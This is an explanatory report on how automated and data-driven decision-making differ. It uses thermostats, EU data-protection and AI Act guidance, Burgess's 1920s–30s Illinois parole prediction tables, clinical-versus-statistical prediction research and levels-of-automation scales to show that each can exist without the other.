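# Automated and data-driven decision-making: where they differ and whether one can exist without the other

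## What do "automated" and "data-driven" mean?

A decision is automated if a device or program makes it without a person taking part at the time. It is data-driven if it is based on patterns in records of past cases, whether a person or a machine makes it. Both practices predate computers. Mechanical thermostats controlled heating in the nineteenth century, and by then life insurers had long set their premiums from tables of deaths. Current software usually combines the two. A spam filter, for example, applies a rule derived from many old messages and moves a new message to the junk folder without the mailbox owner's involvement. Such products are so common that writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

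"Automated" and "data-driven" can mean quite different things for the person affected by a decision. When a woman's claim for housing benefit fails, a program may have applied an income limit from the regulations, or a clerk may have turned her down after seeing a fraud score. A newspaper might call either one an automated, data-driven decision. If the program rejected her claim, she would want to know whether the programmers entered the right limit and whether anybody can make an exception. Her questions about the clerk's decision would be whose records the score was based on and how far the clerk relied on it.

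### Decision, algorithm, model, inference

Both definitions depend on more basic terms. An *algorithm* is a procedure with steps definite enough that anyone who follows them correctly gets the same result. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, suggests thinking of an algorithm as a computer program, as a rough rule of thumb. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit*, a guide for people who investigate state systems, compares an algorithm to a recipe. The recipe is the better comparison here because a person can follow an algorithm without a computer, as a clerk does when adding up points on a paper form.

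*Decision* is harder to define. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses it only for the output of the procedure, but in ordinary speech it suggests somebody weighing things up. Winters, Cavello and Richardson, in *Lineage Entries*, a set of commentaries on American legal definitions, note that lawyers could read the word as a psychological process or as an outcome with consequences. The outcome reading is more practical for comparing systems because it covers both a thermostat and a judge without implying that the thermostat has a mind.

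A *model*, in the statistical sense, is the set of patterns that a computer or a statistician has extracted from data. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a spam filter. A company feeds a computer messages that people have labelled "spam" or "non-spam", and the computer finds features that correlate with the spam label, such as phrases like "magic weight loss pill" or certain sending addresses. These correlations make up the model.

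*Statistical inference* is the step from the old messages to a new one. Suppose that 1,000 past messages contained a certain phrase and that people had labelled 950 of them spam. The simplest estimate of the probability that a new message with that phrase is spam is 950 divided by 1,000, or 95 per cent. That figure is the spam rate among past messages that share one feature with the new message, which is itself either spam or not. The estimate alone doesn't move the message to the junk folder. Somebody has to add an instruction such as "move whatever scores above 90 per cent", and the choice of 90 depends on how many good messages the owner is willing to lose.

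### Two ways of using the words

In one common usage, "automated" and "data-driven" name opposite kinds of system, distinguished by who makes the final decision. An automated system makes it alone, while a data-driven system supplies figures to a person, who then decides. In this usage, a manager who studies the sales figures before closing a shop has made a data-driven decision, and a ticket barrier that stays shut has made an automated one. The distinction is reasonable because an affected person can appeal to whoever makes the final decision, and because European data-protection law attaches special rules to decisions that no human took part in.

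Amnesty's glossary makes nearly the same distinction. It defines an "algorithmic decision-making system" as one that an organisation uses in, or to support, the steps of a decision, and an "automated" one as an algorithmic system with no human involved. Automated systems are therefore a subset of algorithmic ones rather than their opposite. This usage is also hard to maintain consistently. In the introduction to the same toolkit, Amnesty counts systems that predict welfare fraud or triage visa applications as automated decision-making systems, without mentioning whether an official acts on the result.

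The law article *When is a decision automated?* begins with a British example of the same loose usage. Between 2015 and 2020 the Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three levels of risk, based partly on nationality. Public officers then gave each application more or less scrutiny depending on the level. The article describes this as an automated system to support visa decisions, which is fair if "automated" refers only to the sorting, since officers still examined the applications.

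In the other usage, the two words name separate properties, and a system may have both, either one, or neither. EU data-protection regulators took a similar view in their 2017 draft guidelines on profiling under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, a law firm summary, reports that the regulators treated profiling and automated decision-making as independent of each other. Their example was a speeding fine based solely on a speed camera, where the decision is automated but nobody has profiled the driver. *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a summary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the regulators also said automated decisions can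 rest on any type of data. Profiling is narrower than "data-driven" because it concerns only people, but the same reasoning applies to both.

The definitions here follow this second usage because it works best for the comparison. A step or a whole decision is *automated* when a device or program carries it out without human input at the time. It is *data-driven* when it rests on a rule or estimate that someone has derived statistically from records of past cases. "Statistically" means by a method that another person could run again on the same records and get the same result. A *rule-based system* applies rules that people wrote rather than rules learned from past cases.

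### An alarm clock and two thermostats

An alarm clock that its owner has set to 7:00 keeps the time, compares it with the setting, and sounds the buzzer when the two match. The act is automated because it happens while the owner is asleep. The clock uses no record of earlier mornings, so the buzzer still sounds at seven if she went to bed at four or has slept through the last ten alarms.

IAPP's *Automated decision making or automated decision execution* proposes, for the GDPR, asking whether a tool makes a decision or merely executes one that humans have already made. By that test the clock decides nothing, because its owner decided the night before. The distinction is reasonable for a lawyer applying a statute, but as a general test it would exclude too much. The speed camera also executes what people decided beforehand, and so does any benefits program that applies a written income limit.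 The definition above includes these cases because it depends only on whether a person takes part at the time of the act.

Sources also disagree on whether systems that only follow fixed rules count as automated decision-making. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a book chapter on social security, treats automated decision-making as a subset of artificial intelligence (AI). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations can build automated decision-making systems without AI, using predefined rules and programmed logic. The EDPS's view is more convincing, because software that rejects every claimant above an income limit affects people whether or not it counts as AI.

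A thermostat is a little more complicated. Suppose the owner sets it to 20 °C, and the maker has built it to switch the heating on at 19.5 and off at 20.5. The room starts at 21 with the heating off. It cools to 20.2, and nothing changes. At 19.5 the heating comes on, the room warms, and at 20.2 the heating is still running; it stops at 20.5. Written out, with *T* for the temperature, the rule is:

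- if *T* is 19.5 or lower, heating on;
- if *T* is 20.5 or higher, heating off;
- if *T* lies between the two, leave the heating as it is.

At a reading of 20.2, the radiator is therefore cold if the room is cooling and hot if it is warming. The gap between the two switching temperatures keeps the boiler from turning on and off every few seconds around a single threshold. The device has a memory in a limited sense, since what it does next depends on whether the heating is already on. But it keeps no record from which anyone could work out a rate or a pattern, and it will switch at the same two temperatures next winter.

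A learning thermostat logs each time the owner turns the heating up. On five weekday mornings she does so at 6:40, 6:50, 6:45, 7:05 and 6:50. The simplest program takes the average, which is 6:50, and from the following Monday it raises the target to 20 °C at that time without her input. Real products may use more elaborate methods, but even a simple average makes this a different kind of device, because its schedule is an estimate from past cases. If she had got up an hour later that week, the schedule would be an hour later too. If she was working an unusual shift, the thermostat will heat the house at the wrong time even though it is working correctly.

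Even this device is only partly data-driven. Once the schedule has set the target, the heating still turns on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5, according to a rule the maker wrote.

In both thermostats, a temperature reading is *data as an input*, a fact about the present case to which the device applies its rule. In the learning thermostat, the log of adjustments is also *data as the source of the rule*, and only this second use of data makes a device data-driven in the sense defined above. One quick test is whether today's rule would be different if last month's records had been different, which is not true of the plain thermostat.

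If "data-driven" means "responsive to data", it is hard to name a working system that the term excludes. A plain thermostat clearly qualifies, because it does nothing until it receives a measurement and switches the boiler according to that measurement. But an alarm clock also responds to the time, a speed camera to a vehicle's speed, and a judge to the file on her desk.

A stronger version of the reply concerns the origin of the half-degree margin. If the maker's engineers chose it after a statistical analysis of service records from a thousand boilers, then the rule does come from past cases, though nothing about the device on the wall would reveal it. This is correct, so the definition has to count that thermostat's margin as data-driven, but not the margin of an identical thermostat whose engineer picked it by feel. The result is odd if "data-driven" describes how a device behaves, but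 less odd if it describes where a rule came from. An owner needs to know that origin when the rule is bad, because a new sensor fixes a false reading but not a margin worked out from the wrong boilers.

### Where the devices and the judges fall

The same two questions apply to people. A judge who bases a sentence on the case file, the law and her own experience is not automated. She is not data-driven either, though that depends on the word "statistically": she has learned from past cases, but nobody could rerun her experience on the same cases and recover her rule. If she also considers a *risk score*, a number or category that estimates how likely an outcome such as a new arrest is for people with similar records, part of her decision has a statistical basis, but it is still not automated because she passes the sentence herself.

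| | No statistical rule or estimate from past cases | A statistical rule or estimate from past cases |
|---|---|---|
| **A device carries out the final act** | Alarm clock; thermostat | Learning thermostat |
| **A person makes the final decision** | Unaided judge | Judge with a risk score |

A learning thermostat is both automated and data-driven, which is a problem for anyone who holds that the two words are opposites. The unaided judge, who is neither, is not much of a problem for them, since opposites can leave room for cases in between. They could reply that the label depends only on who or what makes the final decision, so a learning thermostat is simply automated. No fact about thermostats rules this out, but it leaves them without a word for what the learning thermostat and the risk score have in common, which is that both go wrong when the old records are a poor guide to the new case.

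The rows are less clear-cut than the columns. They sort by who performs the last step, so a judge who copied every score without considering it would still be in the bottom row. The EDPS argues that a process becomes in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, though it does not say that systems which only recommend are automated decision-making systems. How often people do this is an empirical question.

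### Three things that "automation" can mean

Confusion also arises because people can automate either the application of a rule or its discovery. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three forms of automation.

The oldest form of automation turns rules that people have already written into software. Government agencies do this when a program checks claims against existing eligibility policy, and employers do it when a program rejects applicants who lack a minimum qualification. Machine learning has no obvious role. The program applies the rule the same way every time, but programmers can make mistakes when translating policy into code, or find the policy vague and fill the gap themselves, which amounts to making policy. Software also has bugs. Over some twenty years, British courts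 convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from a faulty system. Automation is also rigid, because a form has room only for what its designers foresaw. Barocas and colleagues describe an assessor for a state care programme who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

In another form of automation, there is no written rule at first, only the informal judgment of the people doing the job. Machine learning finds a rule that reproduces their past decisions, and software then applies it in their place. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a program that grades essays as human graders would. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an older case from the 1980s, when a British medical school with too many applicants built a program to sort them, using admission files from earlier years as training data. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant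 background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so.

In the remaining form, a computer looks for patterns that predict some outcome of interest, rather than following a written policy or copying how people decided in the past. Someone then bases decisions on the predictions, such as where police should patrol, given where past crimes occurred, or which applicants should get a loan, given how similar borrowers repaid. The computer automates the development of the decision rule. Barocas and colleagues point out that people can apply such a rule by hand, or software can apply it automatically.

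Their vocabulary differs here from the definitions above. Under those definitions, if a computer discovers a rule and a loan officer applies it, the rule is data-driven but the lending decision is not automated. The disagreement is only about words, but it explains a lot of imprecise usage. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a definition of machine learning as "an automated process of discovering correlations". "Automated" there describes how the correlations are found, and a reader who applies it to the final decision has unknowingly switched to a different process.

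The plain thermostat belongs with the written rules. The learning thermostat belongs with the imitated judgments, because its log records what the owner chose to do. It is designed to do what she would have done, whether or not that is a good idea. A thermostat that logged how long the house takes to warm up, and used the log to reach 20 °C by seven, would be predicting an outcome, as a risk score for new arrests does. Systems that imitate past decisions repeat the habits of the people who made them. Systems that predict outcomes have other weaknesses, and one is that their records contain only what somebody noted down. For example, Zuiderveen Borgesius cites the argument that police records will over-represent the neighbourhoods where police have looked hardest.

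### The European Commission on simple rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies only to what it defines as an AI system, so whether a simple rule-following device meets that definition has legal consequences. The European Commission gives its official interpretation in *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which it approved in draft on 6 February 2025 and adopted on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

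The Commission splits the definition into seven elements, some of which resemble the two properties in the table. "Autonomy" is some degree of independence from human involvement. A program qualifies even if a person types in the facts, as long as it then produces an output that nobody has controlled or exactly specified. "Adaptiveness" is the capacity to keep learning while in use, which the Commission treats as optional and separate from autonomy. "Inference" mostly determines which systems qualify. An AI system must infer how to generate its outputs, and the Act's recitals exclude systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

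Simple rule-based systems are therefore outside the definition. The Commission's examples include standard spreadsheets and a database query for all customers who bought a given product last month. The Commission does not mention alarm clocks or thermostats, but both follow fixed rules that people set, so by its reasoning neither is an AI system and both fall outside the Act, even though they are fully automated.

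The Commission does count expert systems, which are more elaborate rule-based systems, as AI. It gives the example of early medical diagnosis programs, which drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms using doctors' knowledge that their builders had encoded. These programs learned nothing from records, but they qualify because "inference" in the guidelines covers logical deduction from encoded knowledge as well as statistical learning. It is not obvious where deduction starts, since "Below 19.5, switch on; the reading is 19.4; so switch on" is a short deduction. The Commission's examples do not settle the point. It lists search methods among the techniques that count as AI, but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves with a hand-written scoring function, and elsewhere it refers to certain "non-AI" medical expert systems.

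By contrast, the Commission excludes simple statistical programs because of their performance. One example is a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, which draws on past cases and, the Commission concedes, may technically count as machine learning. The learning thermostat that averaged five mornings would probably be excluded too, while a rival product with a more complex model would probably count as an AI system, though both are data-driven for the same reason. The legal category therefore matches neither column of the table, because it includes expert systems that learned nothing from data but excludes simple averages of past data.

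Critics attacked these exclusions as soon as the draft appeared. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to the suggestion that long-established use indicates mere "basic data processing", and to the appeal to performance. It also challenged a passage that lists linear and logistic regression, standard methods for making an estimate from a few facts about a case, among the optimisation methods outside the definition. The ICCL argued that this exclusion can apply only where regression speeds up another calculation, and that a regression that helps decide who receives public assistance falls within the Act. In *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, the law firm Linklaters called long use "hardly a principled basis" for the term "basic data processing". The Commission kept the disputed passages in the July text. The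 ICCL's reading of the regression passage seems more sensible, since the Act expressly covers systems that evaluate eligibility for benefits, but it does not bind the courts.

The guidelines are clearer about who makes the final decision. The Commission distinguishes a recommendation, such as a suggested hire whom people then evaluate, from a decision, which takes effect without human intervention. It adds that recommendations become decisions if an employer applies them automatically, which can happen without any change to the model or its data.

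## Can a system be data-driven without being automated?

A system can be data-driven without being automated, if "automated" means that a machine does the work. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a method for estimating how likely a prisoner in Illinois was to break the terms of parole, which is supervised release before the end of a sentence. He based his estimates on the records of earlier parolees, and a person could work them out on paper by counting no higher than twenty-one. Illinois began using the method in 1933. The parole board read the estimate, along with much other material, and decided for itself whether to release the man.

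The answer is less simple if "automated" has a wider meaning. Some writers hold that a fixed formula automates a decision even when a clerk applies it with a pencil. Burgess's tables can also seem outdated as an example, because no clerk could calculate the output of a large modern model. Both objections have some merit, but they use "automated" in different senses.

### Life tables

Insurers were making predictions from records long before Burgess. A life table lists, for each age, the proportion of people who died before their next birthday. The astronomer Edmond Halley published one for the city of Breslau in 1693. If ten of 1,000 people alive at forty died before they turned forty-one, the death rate at forty is 1 per cent. An insurer that insures forty-year-olds for £1,000 each for a year therefore has to collect about £10 from each customer to cover the claims, before expenses. A clerk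 who looks up an applicant's age and reads off the premium is using statistical inference without a machine.

In *Parole Prediction*, a review of the first three decades of this research, Schuessler (1955) compared the parole researcher's procedure to the life insurance statistician's. Both sort past cases into groups, work out how often the event happened in each group, and use those rates to predict future cases. The arithmetic is comparable, but an insurer with thousands of policies doesn't need to know which customers will die, while a parole board has to decide about one man. The table shows only how men like him have behaved.

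### Scoring a prisoner on paper

Burgess started with the official parole files of 3,000 men, 1,000 from each of three Illinois institutions. He took twenty-one factors from the files, including offence, earlier criminal record, family circumstances, age, conduct in prison and work record. According to Vold's *Prediction Methods and Parole* (1931), Burgess then divided each factor into subclasses and calculated what proportion of the men in each subclass had violated parole. Among the 1,000 men from the prison at Joliet, 28.4 per cent had violated parole. The rate was 44.4 per cent for men with no work record, 30.3 for those with casual work, 24.3 for those with irregular work and 12.2 for those with regular work.

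No single factor could support a prediction. More than half of the men with no work record kept to their parole, and some of the regular workers did not. Burgess therefore combined the factors by counting. A man earned one point for each factor on which he belonged to a subclass with a violation rate below the average for his prison, and nothing for the others. In symbols,

score = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₂₁

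where each *x* is 1 if the man's subclass did better than the prison average and 0 if it did not. Burgess then grouped the men by score and calculated a violation rate for each group. The results for Joliet, with the number of violators worked out from his percentages, were:

| Points | Men | Violators | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
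| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0% |

The rates rise steadily as the points fall, which persuaded Burgess and others that the method worked. But the top and bottom bands are small. The 1.5 per cent at the top is one man out of 68, and the 76 per cent at the bottom is 19 out of 25.

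Scoring a new prisoner takes a few minutes. If, for example, a man at Joliet has held jobs on and off, the scorer classes his work record as irregular. That subclass had a violation rate of 24.3 per cent, below the average of 28.4 per cent, so he gets a point. If he also falls into a better-than-average subclass on nine of the other twenty factors, his total is ten. Of the 88 earlier men with ten points, 34.1 per cent had violated parole, and that becomes his estimate.

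Suppose a different scorer reads the same file and calls the man's work casual. Casual workers had a rate of 30.3 per cent, just above the average, so he loses the point and drops to nine, and his estimated risk rises to 43.9 per cent. Although the points were added mechanically, a person had to judge which categories fitted each man. Vold thought such inconsistency between scorers was a serious weakness of the method. Burgess's "social type" factor had subclasses including hobo, ne'er-do-well, drunkard and gangster, and a man could easily be several of these at once. Vold doubted that a second person could classify 1,000 cases the same way Burgess had.

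Even so, the method is fully data-driven. Burgess chose the factors and drew up the subclasses, but the violation rates of men paroled in the early 1920s determined that casual work counted against a man. If the rate for casual workers had been 27 per cent instead of 30.3, the same prisoner would have earned the point with either scorer.

The scoring was crude. A man with regular work got one point, the same as a man with irregular work, although men with regular work violated parole half as often. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, who were doing similar research at Harvard, weighted the factors instead. Their score was the sum of the failure percentages for each subclass a man belonged to, which took more work but could still be done on paper. Scoring by hand lost the researchers very little accuracy. Vold scored 1,192 Minnesota cases with and without weights, and the two methods ranked the men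 in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. Schuessler adds that a later table with only twelve factors predicted as well as one with all twenty-one.

There wasn't much accuracy to lose. The sociologists Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan proposed measuring a table by how many errors it saves compared with making the same prediction for everyone. On the Joliet figures, predicting success for all 1,000 men would have produced 285 errors. A user of the table would predict failure only for the 110 men with six points or fewer, because only in those bands did more than half violate parole. He would be wrong about 34 of them and miss about 209 violators with higher scores, for a total of 243 errors, about 15 per cent fewer than without the table. Ohlin and Duncan applied their measure to twenty-two published tables and, as Schuessler reports, found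 an average improvement of 16 per cent.

The tables also went out of date. Michael Hakeem compared a 1938 Illinois table with the outcomes of 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, and found fewer violations than the table predicted in every score group. Ohlin found the same with some 8,000 men paroled between 1936 and 1944. *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) had already reported a similar gap. Violations at one institution were 40 per cent below expectation, and still 18.8 per cent below after allowing for the board's preference for good risks. Burgess took this as a sign that parole supervision and criminal justice generally had improved. He may have been right, but such an improvement would make an old table inaccurate. Ohlin's remedy was to adjust the rates every year, using violations in the first year of parole to estimate the eventual total.

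### Clinical and statistical prediction

Burgess's work raised the question of whether an expert or a formula predicts better from the same facts about a person. Psychologists argued about this for decades, and Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the dispute its standard form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The dispute is about two ways of combining facts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later described the clinical way, in which a person thinks the facts over informally, perhaps after discussing them with others. In the mechanical way, an explicit procedure such as an equation produces the prediction.

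A prediction is "mechanical" in this sense if the facts determine the result once somebody has fixed the procedure. The word is misleading because it suggests a machine. Two people who total the same form must get the same answer, whether or not one of them uses an adding machine. A psychologist who enters test results into a computer, reads the printout and then forms an overall impression has still used the clinical method.

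A mechanical prediction is not necessarily data-driven. A committee could decide, without looking at past cases, that a prisoner loses two points for each earlier conviction and gains one for a job offer. Applying that formula would be mechanical but not data-driven. Burgess's score was both.

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer added a distinction between how people collect facts and how they combine them, and pointed out that judgment can enter at either point. An interviewer might use judgment to rate a prisoner's attitude from one to five, and a clerk might then put the rating into a formula. Or a prisoner might sit a standard test with a fixed marking scheme, and a psychologist might weigh up the results in her head. Burgess's method was like the first example, because a scorer had to use judgment to call someone a ne'er-do-well but then only had to count.

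An experiment in Illinois combined judgment and scoring. The state had hired sociologists, including Ferris Laune, to apply Burgess's scoring method to the male prisoners who came before the parole board, as Laune reported in *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability*. Laune thought the files missed too much and wanted factors to supplement them, so he asked several inmates for their hunches about the parole prospects of 150 men they knew. The hunches correlated moderately with the Burgess scores, at between 0.34 and 0.54. By 1950 researchers could check the hunches against the later conduct of 110 of the men. According to Schuessler, the hunches had done slightly worse than the Burgess method, and neither had done much better than predictions based on the overall violation rate.

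Sawyer concluded from the studies he reviewed that combining facts mechanically worked at least as well as combining them by judgment, regardless of how people had collected them. People were useful as observers but less useful for combining their observations.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, is the broadest test. This meta-analysis pooled the results of 136 earlier studies of human health and behaviour that compared the accuracy of the two methods. On average, mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and clinical prediction in 6 to 16 per cent. In about half, the two were about equally accurate.

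The formulas' advantage is real but modest, and a particular parole board cannot tell from an average over so many kinds of prediction how it would fare. Beating an expert also means little if the expert predicts poorly, as the parole tables suggest. The studies' design matters more here than the size of the effect, because they compared formulas with unaided judgment rather than machines with people. The gain in accuracy therefore comes from the fixed formula and would remain if a clerk did the sum.

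### Does a fixed formula turn the clerk into a machine?

Suppose that Illinois had ordered its board to refuse parole to anyone with fewer than ten points. At Joliet the rule would have kept 397 of the 1,000 men in prison, including about 195 who in fact kept to their parole. If a prisoner with nine points brought a letter from an employer and a good explanation for his patchy work record, the clerk might sympathise and check the total, but would still have to refuse him. If the state later replaced the clerk with a computer, the prisoner would get the same decision, so it seems arbitrary to call the decision automated only after the computer arrives.

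In *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, a 2018 report from the research group Upturn and the Omidyar Network, Rieke, Bogen and Robinson define automated decisions as those made "with the aid of systems that limit human judgment". They say such decisions are older than the digital computer, since complex and opaque rules have long guided companies and governments. On this view, a clerk using a rulebook or a parole table can produce an automated decision.

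The definition captures something that matters to the people affected. A common complaint about automated systems is that nobody can make an exception, and this applies fully to the prisoner with nine points. A definition that required a device would exclude his case. It would also let an agency avoid any rules about automation by printing out its software and hiring someone to follow it.

But the objection is about rules and has little to do with statistics. A clerk who applies a written income limit to a benefit claim is just as bound as one who applies a parole score, even though the limit is not based on records of past cases. Neither clerk can use her own judgment, because she has been ordered to follow the result. The same parole table, with the same rates, could come with or without such an order.

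The Illinois parole board used statistical estimates of whether prisoners would fail on parole, but its members made the decisions. Burgess told the American Prison Association in 1936 that they had to use their own judgment, and that using the estimate "too mechanically" would defeat its purpose. The board also had a psychiatrist's report, the man's criminal history, a parole officer's report on the job and home waiting for him, and a hearing with the prisoner, and it was also supposed to consider public feeling. It could keep a man in prison because his town was still angry, even if only 1.5 per cent of his group were expected to fail, and it could release a man from a group in which 85 per cent would probably fail. Parole officers received the figures too, and Burgess saw their task as preventing the predicted failures.

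So the objection, at least in its strict form, doesn't apply to a person who is free to depart from the formula. The Illinois board consulted a data-driven estimate, but no rule determined its decision.

Rieke and colleagues could reply that their definition uses the word "limit", not "remove". A score of 85 per cent surely narrows what a cautious board will consider, even if the law leaves the board free to decide otherwise. They treat automation as a matter of degree and say that most automated decisions are only partly automated. In their example of a mortgage application, software produces a credit score and a human analyst reviews it before the lender decides. By that standard, the Illinois board's decisions were perhaps slightly automated.

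Almost everything limits judgment to some extent. A statute that sets a maximum sentence limits a judge, and so do precedents, budgets and the opinions of colleagues. If any limit were enough to make a decision partly automated, every official decision would qualify and the term would no longer distinguish between them. A more useful test is discretion, meaning that the decider has both the authority and the practical ability to reach a different result. A board that hears fifty cases in a morning, with nothing in each file except a number, has the authority but little practical ability, so the objection that its decisions are partly automated applies almost fully.

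In Meehl's classic argument for discretion, a formula may put the chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90 per cent, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. People tend to find such exceptions too often, however. If the average result in the meta-analysis holds for a given board, members who often override the score on a hunch will make more mistakes than if they had followed it. That is a reason to bind them to the score, though an uncomfortable one for anyone who values the prisoner's chance to be heard. The point about definitions still holds, because the members are free to decide even if they decide worse.

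The objection is partly right. The sociologist at Joliet could not give an extra point to a man he liked. If he had, the man would have scored ten, but the figure of 34.1 per cent described men who had earned their ten points by the same rule, so it would not have applied to him. A statistical estimate has to follow a fixed procedure, or it isn't an estimate from the records. If following a rule counts as automation, then every data-driven decision includes at least one automated step, although the person using the estimate can still decide freely.

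### Models too large for paper

The other objection is that Burgess's tables, though not automated, are a poor guide to current systems. Twenty-one points on a form are easy to add by hand, but a modern machine-learning model may combine thousands of facts through millions or billions of multiplications. A clerk doing one multiplication every ten seconds, day and night, would need a little over three centuries to do a billion. The calculation is only arithmetic, so a person could do it in principle, but in practice a model of that size needs a machine to calculate the estimate from the facts.

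That is true, and for large models it ends the argument, but "automated" now has a different sense. The clerk with the binding rule was automated because he had no choice, although he used no machine. Here, the system is automated because a machine produces the estimate, even if the person who receives it is free to use it however she likes.

A model that is hard to explain may still be easy to compute, so its obscurity alone does not show that a machine must run it. Rieke and colleagues observe that the patterns in predictive models can quickly become too complex for humans to understand, and that most people struggle to think about a model with more than two features. But people can calculate a score without understanding the model behind it. A clerk can total a Burgess form perfectly without any idea why casual work earns no points.

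Plenty of data-driven models are also small. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, a journalist's guide to the scores used in American courts, calls an assessment "actuarial" if it rests on a statistical model, and reserves "algorithmic" for the kind in which a computer works through the steps to the score. It notes that the model may be as simple as a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability. A made-up example with two facts is enough to show how little work this can involve. Let

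*z* = −1 + 0.5 × (earlier arrests) − 0.03 × (age − 20)

and let the probability of a new arrest be 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), where *e* is about 2.718. For a man of thirty with two earlier arrests, *z* is −1 + 1 − 0.3, or −0.3, and the probability comes to about 43 per cent. A clerk could do this with a pocket calculator. With a printed sheet that converts each value of *z* into a percentage, he could do it with a pencil.

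Today a computer would normally find the numbers −1, 0.5 and 0.03, and Illinois researchers were already putting parole records on punched cards for tabulation by the middle of the twentieth century. But as Barocas and colleagues point out, automating the discovery of a rule is different from automating its application. Using a computer to find a rule does not make every later use of that rule automated. Otherwise, a nurse who looked up a dose in a reference book would be making an automated decision whenever a computer had analysed the drug trial.

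The Appeal says that risk assessments in American criminal justice go back at least to the 1930s, but that for decades they were clinical and relied on expert judgment. Illinois was an exception. In 1955, Schuessler called it the only state that had arranged to compile such statistics continuously and use them in choosing whom to parole. Scoring on paper was therefore rare for a long time, and data-driven decisions usually involve machines today, but they don't have to. A machine is needed when there is too much calculation to do by hand, which can also be true of a program that people wrote themselves and that has learned nothing from past cases, such as one that applies a country's whole tax code.

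### The answer in each sense

In the objections, "automated" means either that a machine is involved or that a rule leaves the decider no choice. The definition at the start of this report instead requires a device or program to act without human input at the time. Four data-driven arrangements show how a system can meet some of these conditions without meeting others.

| Arrangement | Machine used to apply the rule? | Machine makes the final decision alone? | Rule binds the decider? |
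|---|---|---|---|
| Paper score, board free to depart from it | No | No | No |
| Paper score, clerk must follow a cut-off | No | No | Yes |
| Large model, official free to depart from it | Yes | No | No |
| Learning thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If using a machine to make a decision makes it automated, a decision can be data-driven without being automated only when the model is small enough to apply by hand. People can apply life tables and Burgess's scores by hand, but not a model that takes a billion steps.

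If "automated" means that a machine acts alone, a system can be data-driven without being automated, whatever the size of its model. The official in the third row may depend on a computer for her estimate, but she still makes the decision. The clerk with the cut-off also makes a data-driven decision that isn't automated. Some people will think this is the wrong result, since his only contribution is the addition.

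If a decision is automated when a rule binds the decider, then whether a data-driven decision is automated depends on the instructions that come with the estimate. By this test, the clerk's decision is automated and the Illinois board's was not, though both could have worked from the same sheet of paper. The official with the large model, like the board, is free to decide for herself, but the program calculated the estimate without her. Calling the whole process "automated" or "not automated" would therefore misdescribe one part of it.

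## Which steps are automated when a person makes the final decision?

A decision usually takes several steps, and the person who takes the last one may have had no part in the others. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of "levels of automation" to describe such combinations of human and automated work. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, presents the scale as a response to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. When the research agency Revealing Reality (2025) studied public attitudes to automation in recruitment, participants often still saw only two possibilities, a human decision or a fully automated one.

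### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. When two aircraft are on crossing paths, for example, radar finds their positions. A person or a computer then works out that they will come too close in four minutes, chooses which one should climb, and sends the instruction to the pilot. A computer might predict the conflict and leave the rest to a controller, or it might do everything. The model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far.

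For the degree of automation, Parasuraman and colleagues used a scale of ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
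8. It acts, and informs the person only if she asks.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform her.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

At level 5, the computer acts only if the person agrees. At level 6, it acts unless she objects in time, and from level 7 she finds out afterwards, if at all. A plain thermostat is at about level 8, because it switches the boiler without telling the owner, who has to check. Versions of the scale differ. In one for air traffic controllers on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, the computer ranks the options at level 3 rather than narrowing them to a few. This may make little difference to a busy controller, who may not read the whole list.

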